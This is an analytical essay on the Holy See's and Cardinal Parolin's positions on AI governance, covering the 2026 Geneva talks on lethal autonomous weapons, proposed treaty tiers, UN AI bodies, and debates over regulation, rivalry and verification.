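The Holy See warns in the working paper that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two automated defences might each treat the other's reaction as an attack and exchange fire before any officer understood what was happening. This concern doesn't depend on theology, and it would remain even if machines had good judgment.

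The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In its Security Council statement of 25 September 2025, the Holy See said that bringing AI into nuclear command and control adds "new unknown risks" to deterrence, which it already considers fragile and morally troubling. It also feared miscalculation as states build AI into missile defence and space systems. Parolin's name appears only in a footnote to the statement, so the argument is the Holy See's. In July 2026, the Vatican promoted a declaration in Rome on nuclear disarmament and limits to military AI (INFOVATICANA's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional*, 2026).

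### The two-tier proposal

The working paper of November 2026 contains the Holy See's most specific proposal. States would agree to a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while they negotiate a treaty. The treaty would have two tiers, as INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains. It would ban autonomous weapons that "target human beings", along with any that "can be expected" to kill or injure people by accident, and regulate the rest.

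Applying this depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes one as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

A missile interceptor that fires by itself fits that description, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide. It aims at an object, so it would normally belong in the regulated tier, and the Holy See does not dispute in the paper that states may defend themselves by force. But interceptors sometimes hit the wrong target. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what "can be expected" means. An interceptor over open sea, set to ignore anything as slow as an airliner, would probably fall outside the ban, while one with a record of hitting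 friendly planes might not.

If the moratorium covers everything in the expert group's description, states would have to switch off their automatic air defences during the talks, but could switch them on again once the treaty was in force. The Holy See surely does not intend this, so it needs to exempt air defences or define the weapons more narrowly.

It is less clear whether the proposed ban covers a drone that patrols a front line and attacks whatever looks like a tank. Read narrowly, the ban doesn't cover it, because the drone targets a vehicle rather than human beings, and the crew's deaths aren't accidental, since killing them is part of the purpose. The moral argument for the ban does apply, because the drone chooses which people die. So either "target human beings" includes people inside a vehicle, or the ban is narrower than the moral argument for it. On roads where civilians also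 drive, accidental deaths are easy to foresee, and the drone would be illegal on either reading.

The ban covers a sentry gun that detects people near a border and shoots them, however accurate it is. The army could keep the gun legal by having it alert a guard, who looks at the picture and decides whether to fire. But if the guard gets two hundred alerts a night and approves them all, the gun would be under human control in name only. The Holy See itself describes this danger in the paper.

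### The talks in Geneva

The states in the CCW had been discussing these weapons for more than seven years by their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Monsignor John Putzer, speaking there for the Holy See, expressed disappointment at the results and asked for an international framework. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) blamed the slow progress on resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia.

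From 2024 to 2026 the expert group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which meant drafting possible contents for an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. That month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called the November conference the clearest path to negotiations.

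According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told states that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though INFOVATICANA gives the date as 3 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards treaty talks. But Turkey said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

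The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported on it in detail from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By the evening of 19 November, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The Holy See's working paper is dated the same day, so it probably came too late to change any government's instructions.

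The talks ran through Friday night. At around two in the morning, the text still had states agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, also blames the United States for helping to whittle down the text, but the last-minute objections he describes are all Russian.

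None of the Holy See's four demands was adopted. The treaty it had hoped for by 2026 has no negotiating mandate, and under the consensus rule Russia or the United States can block the next step too.

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to make them elsewhere. There are enough of them to do so, since Human Rights Watch counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in May 2026. If they negotiated at a UN conference open to all states, where the Holy See could vote, Russia and the United States would probably stay away, and the treaty might then bind only countries that don't build such weapons.

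The Holy See has supported a weapons ban without the major powers before. In October 2024 it urged all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although no nuclear-armed state belongs to it. Supporters of such treaties point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but it made the weapon disreputable, and most countries gave it up. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which is not bound by it. Governments in their position would face the same pressure to keep autonomous drones. Blinding lasers were banned before they came into wide use, but it may already be too late to do the same with drones.

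## International rules for artificial intelligence

Parolin also wants rules for uses of AI other than weapons. He gave his fullest list of what they should cover on 23 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting on repairing international cooperation. In that speech the Holy See (2024) advocates "a regulatory framework for AI ethics" that covers the whole life of an AI system and deals with data protection, accountability, bias and jobs, among other things. The speech has three sentences on AI, which come after its discussion of poverty and disarmament.

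Hiring software illustrates the list in practice. The developer trains it on the files of past employees, who may never have agreed to that. If the company used to hire mostly men, the software may learn to prefer them. A woman it rejects needs someone who is obliged to answer her complaint, and the recruiters who used to read the applications may lose their work. It makes sense to regulate the system throughout its life, because a single test before the sale would miss much of this. The files are misused before then, and the bias may only show after years of use.

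Jobs differ from the other items on the list. A regulator can order a developer to correct biased software or delete data, but software that replaces recruiters is working as intended. To address the job losses, a government would have to use taxes, retraining or labour law, and Parolin didn't say which he had in mind.

He has also varied on how firm the rules should be. In June 2024 he asked for at least a voluntary code. The "framework for AI ethics" he requested on 23 September could be binding or voluntary, but five days later he told the General Assembly that the Holy See wanted a binding framework. These requests are compatible if he wants a treaty and would accept a code in the meantime, but governments that prefer a voluntary code can also cite him in support.

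At the summit, states adopted the Pact for the Future. In one of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. Parolin took note of the Pact and its annexes, then entered reservations about the terms "sexual and reproductive health", "reproductive rights" and "gender". None of the reservations concerned AI. UN agreements combine many issues, and the Holy See, like other delegations, supports common rules without accepting everything in the agreements that contain them.

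### Who should make the rules

Parolin wants AI governed at several levels, not only by a world regulator. Periódico Avenida reports that in his March 2025 speech on children he quoted Francis's message to that year's World Economic Forum. The message relies on subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that a higher authority should leave to a lower one whatever the lower one can do well. Francis wanted users, families, companies, governments and international organisations each to work at the appropriate level. Parolin also called for urgent collective action and worldwide collaboration.

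On this view, parents decide when a child gets a phone, a hospital checks the software it buys, and a national authority can take a dangerous product off the market. International bodies handle what no country can manage alone. The principle is less helpful when several levels could claim responsibility. If one company's chatbot harms children in forty countries, each country could act, but forty separate investigations of the same software would be wasteful, and the smaller countries might get no answers from the company.

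Leo XIV's July 2025 message to the AI for Good summit, which Parolin signed for him, also encourages participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI". Leo wanted regulatory frameworks that centre on the human person and go beyond usefulness and efficiency. He held that responsibility begins with the people who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share it. He noted that about 2.6 billion people still lack access to communication technologies.

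Glatz (2025) reports that Leo urged leaders to establish "a network" for governing AI. Archbishop Balestrero read the message aloud in Geneva. Existing agencies could do the coordinating Leo asked for without a new institution.

Parolin also signed the July 2026 message, and Balestrero again delivered it, according to Vatican City State's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026). This time Leo could draw on his own encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026) reports that Leo again called for dialogue on AI, said the Holy See remains open to talking with secular organisations, and acknowledged that serious concerns remain. The 2025 message made a more definite request about regulation.

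De Carvalho (2026), in *Holy See*, reports that Balestrero called for robust governance of AI, with accountability and responsibility, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. A message signed by Parolin followed a day later in the same city, but the words reported here are Balestrero's.

Vatican City State has been a member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that organises AI for Good, since 1932. The Vatican is therefore a full participant there, not an observer as in the General Assembly.

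### The Paris summit

Parolin played no visible part in the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Archbishop Gallagher and Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Vatican's culture and education department, represented the Vatican, according to the Catholic News Service story in National Catholic Reporter's *Pope* (2025). Pope Francis sent a letter to President Emmanuel Macron of France, one of the hosts.

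In his *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (Holy See, 2025), Francis repeated his demand for proper human control over the choices AI programs make. He wrote that without such control, AI could show its "fearsome" side. He also hoped the summit would create a public-interest platform on AI, through which every nation could use the technology to develop, fight poverty and protect its own cultures and languages.

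Francis wanted the platform because he thought every people should help to create the data that AI uses. A system trained mostly on English text will contain little information about how a farmer in the Andes describes a sick animal, and its answers may reflect English-speaking assumptions. A ban on bias would not solve this, because somebody has to pay to collect the missing text. Francis was asking governments to build something, while Parolin's list at the Summit of the Future would mostly restrain what others build. Francis also mentioned AI's high energy consumption and wanted later summits to look more closely at how AI affects relationships, information and education.

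US Vice President JD Vance argued the opposite on 11 February. He promised safety precautions but not "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He said countries would win the future of AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and that too much regulation would deter innovators from taking the risks progress needs. He also objected to European rules on taking down content and policing misinformation.

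Vance and Francis shared one concern, that a few organisations would shape what everyone else thinks. Vance warned against letting AI fall under "massive players" who would use it to censor people or control their thoughts, and Francis feared that it would impose uniform cultural models. Vance trusted competition to prevent this, while Francis wanted public institutions to do so. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's non-binding closing declaration.

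### Parolin in August and September 2026

On 30 August 2026, Parolin told reporters at Oria in southern Italy that he was "not a technologist". Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he had heard AI was useful for summarising documents that would otherwise take months to read. He said humanity had always moved forward, but slowly, and that everything had now become incredibly fast. He thought the Church should apply the same principles to AI as to any other discovery, and asked that AI serve people and the common good before profit. He didn't ask governments for anything in the reported remarks.

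He did so seventeen days later, at a conference on faith and reason in the age of AI. Radio Radicale's *Fede e ragione nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) lists the Catholic monthly Il Timone as the organiser and Parolin as the last speaker, with the president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies also speaking. Adibuah places the event in Palazzo Montecitorio, the Chamber's seat. It was probably in Palazzo San Macuto, another of the Chamber's buildings, which is the venue given in both Zazoom's advance notice, *Fede e ragione nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale convegno a Roma* (2026), and a report in Formiche, *La filosofia necessaria al tempo dell’IA. Il confronto tra fede e ragione* (2026).

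Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, had recently called on states and supranational organisations to take responsibility for regulating new technologies. Parolin endorsed this call and, according to the Catholic Herald, wanted common rules, made with "everyone's involvement", that would "genuinely govern this phenomenon". Vatican News reports him as saying that to slow down "is for the future of humanity". This goes beyond what he had asked for in 2024, because bias and data protection can be regulated without slowing anything down.

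Adibuah reports that Parolin made his main remarks in his speech, whereas Vatican News says he made them while answering journalists on the sidelines of the conference. In either case, he was speaking for himself. But if he was answering a question, "slow down" does not establish a considered policy of the Holy See.

A week later, in a prepared speech to a UN meeting in New York on AI and human development, Parolin said it was necessary to "embrace the concept of limits", though limits might at first seem contrary to progress. He warned that in a globalised economy, people with greater technical and economic resources may "impose their own particular vision of reality". He concluded that the international community has a duty to govern the change so that human dignity stays at the centre of decisions. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to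 Development* quotes these passages and dates the speech to 23 September.

Orendain (2026), in *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI*, dates the speech to 24 September and describes it as a call for limits on the fast pace of AI development. The quoted passages don't go quite that far. Parolin presented limits as necessary for thinking well about a technology whose effects people can't predict. Such a limit could be a pause, but it could equally be a refusal to use AI for some purpose, however fast or slowly the technology develops.

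Parolin said that technologies are advancing unpredictably, which makes it hard to assess their long-term impact on human dignity and the common good. This part of the argument also came from Leo, who made it in *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a sentence that the Holy See (2026) quoted at the UN in June. Parolin's spoken "go it alone" and "slow down" remarks are therefore better evidence of his own views than this more polished speech.

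On the same day, Parolin spoke at a meeting for the fortieth anniversary of the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development. He said that states, above all those with the greatest structural difficulties, should have the financial, technological and human resources to develop. Vatican News quotes him as saying that even the minimum conditions are out of reach today. His wish for technology to spread is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. He could resolve this by slowing the development of the most powerful new systems while sharing existing ones, but he didn't make that distinction.

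Parolin addressed the General Assembly on 26 September. Orendain's story, published the day before, is about the earlier meetings, although its headline places the call for limits "at UN General Assembly". In the address, Parolin expressed concern about the breakdown of multilateralism, the practice of settling common problems through institutions that include all states. He also said that people do not owe their dignity to the state, their economic output or "technological capacity", according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin, at UN, underscores dignity of human person, importance of peace*.

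Parolin spoke about regulation again in October, when he opened five days of meetings for the 150th anniversary of a faculty of canon law, the Church's legal system. According to Vatican News, he said law should guide the development of AI and help reduce inequality.

### Countries that "go it alone" and companies that want rules

Parolin did not name the countries that, in his words on 16 September, "want to go it alone". The most likely candidate is the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, circulated a memo on accelerating military AI, which Crux contrasts with the Holy See's appeals in Geneva. Parolin was referring to more than one country, however, and may have had diplomatic reasons for not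 naming them.

The phrase can mean either refusing common rules and racing ahead, or regulating strictly without waiting for other countries, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Parolin's worry makes much more sense about the first, because racing imposes risks on others who had no say, while strict rules mostly burden the country's own companies and those that want to sell there.

Parolin was also cautious about AI companies that ask for regulation. "We hope that it is ethical reasoning that drives this kind of consideration," he said. The same month, on 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI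 kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

Parolin didn't say what other motive he suspected, but his remarks at Oria about profit suggest one. A large company may welcome expensive rules because it can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor. That motive wouldn't make the rules wrong, but it matters more when companies help write the details, since they can ask for tests they already pass and leave out those they would fail. Governments can guard against this by having independent experts draft the tests. Coxon's motive is harder to doubt than a company's, because Coxon had given up the job.

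### An international AI organisation

The Holy See has proposed an international organisation for AI since 2021. Accounts differ on whether it would deal with military AI or with AI in general. Gallagher, not Parolin, described it to the General Assembly in September 2023, and his description supports the general reading. According to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023), the organisation would help countries exchange science and technology for peaceful uses and promote "the common good and integral human development". Gallagher raised the proposal in the same speech as autonomous weapons, which may explain why accounts differ.

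The idea resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Parolin addressed in 2006. That agency inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and countries accept the inspections partly because they get the help. The AI organisation Gallagher describes would offer help but not carry out inspections. Such an organisation would suit Parolin's wish to give poorer states access to technology, but it couldn't verify whether governments were keeping their promises.

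An international AI organisation would also need a founder that the major powers trust. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but the United States is unlikely to welcome a body designed by China. The Holy See has no AI industry and no military alliance, so it might make such a proposal more acceptable, though it couldn't pay for the organisation.

### Innovation, rivalry and enforcement

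Vance's complaint about lost innovation deserves a better answer than the Holy See has given. When a government delays a useful medical system by two years, some patients die who would have lived, and nobody can identify them. Zazoom's *IA Santa Sede* (2026), relaying Vatican News, reports that the Holy See replied in June 2026 that assessing the risks and opportunities of AI is an act of responsibility and not an obstacle to progress. That is fair about assessment, but Parolin also wants rules and limits, which can be obstacles.

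Requiring a company to say who answers for its software would delay AI development very little. A halt on training more powerful systems might delay it a great deal, and would need a correspondingly large danger to justify it. Parolin spoke of the future of humanity when he asked for a slowdown, so he seems to think the danger is that large. He offered no estimate of it, and a person who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to agree with him about a slowdown. His case for accountability and data protection doesn't depend on the size of the danger.

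Rivalry is a harder objection to answer because it applies even to governments that agree with Parolin. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Each would still hesitate to slow down first, fearing that the other would continue in secret and gain better weapons and a stronger economy. Appeals to conscience don't remove that fear, so each side has to be able to check whether the other has slowed down.

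Checking compliance is difficult but probably not hopeless. Inspectors can't find a program copied to a laptop. But training the most powerful systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could visit those. Such visits might be enough to enforce a limit on the largest training runs. They would do nothing about biased hiring software, which national courts and regulators are better placed to deal with.

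Parolin's insistence on "everyone's involvement" also creates a problem because one government can block a treaty that needs everybody, as in the weapons talks. When he spoke about the nuclear test-ban treaty in 2019, it had been waiting more than twenty years for its last ratifications. A treaty among only the willing countries, however, may leave out the ones that matter most. The EU avoids some of this by requiring foreign companies to follow its rules if they want European customers. But only a large market can do that, and the poorer countries Parolin worries about would have to live with rules that Europeans wrote.

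### What governments have agreed

By December 2026 states had no binding global treaty on civilian AI, but they had carried out the Global Digital Compact's two promises, to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts review the evidence and publish a yearly report, but they may not prescribe policy and they don't deal with military AI. Governments can discuss such findings in the Global Dialogue, which has no power to make rules.

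In its statement of 19 June 2026, the Holy See thanked the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and welcomed their mission to evaluate AI's risks and impacts. That support fits the argument about unpredictability that Leo and Parolin both make, since governments can't sensibly limit what nobody has studied. The panel and the dialogue are open to the whole UN membership, so they come close to the general participation Parolin wants, but they have no power to "genuinely govern" AI.

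The closest match to Parolin's 2024 list is a treaty from outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, less than three weeks before the Summit of the Future. The Holy See, an observer at the Council, had taken part in the negotiations. The convention covers the whole life of an AI system and requires states to protect privacy and personal data, ensure accountability and respect equality. It also has an article on human dignity. This binding treaty therefore already covered three of the four topics Parolin named in New York, all except jobs.

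However, the convention binds only the states that ratify it, does not cover national defence, and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, which build most AI. Countries outside Europe can join, but China did not help write it. The convention also does not slow the development of AI, a slowdown Parolin first asked for two years later.
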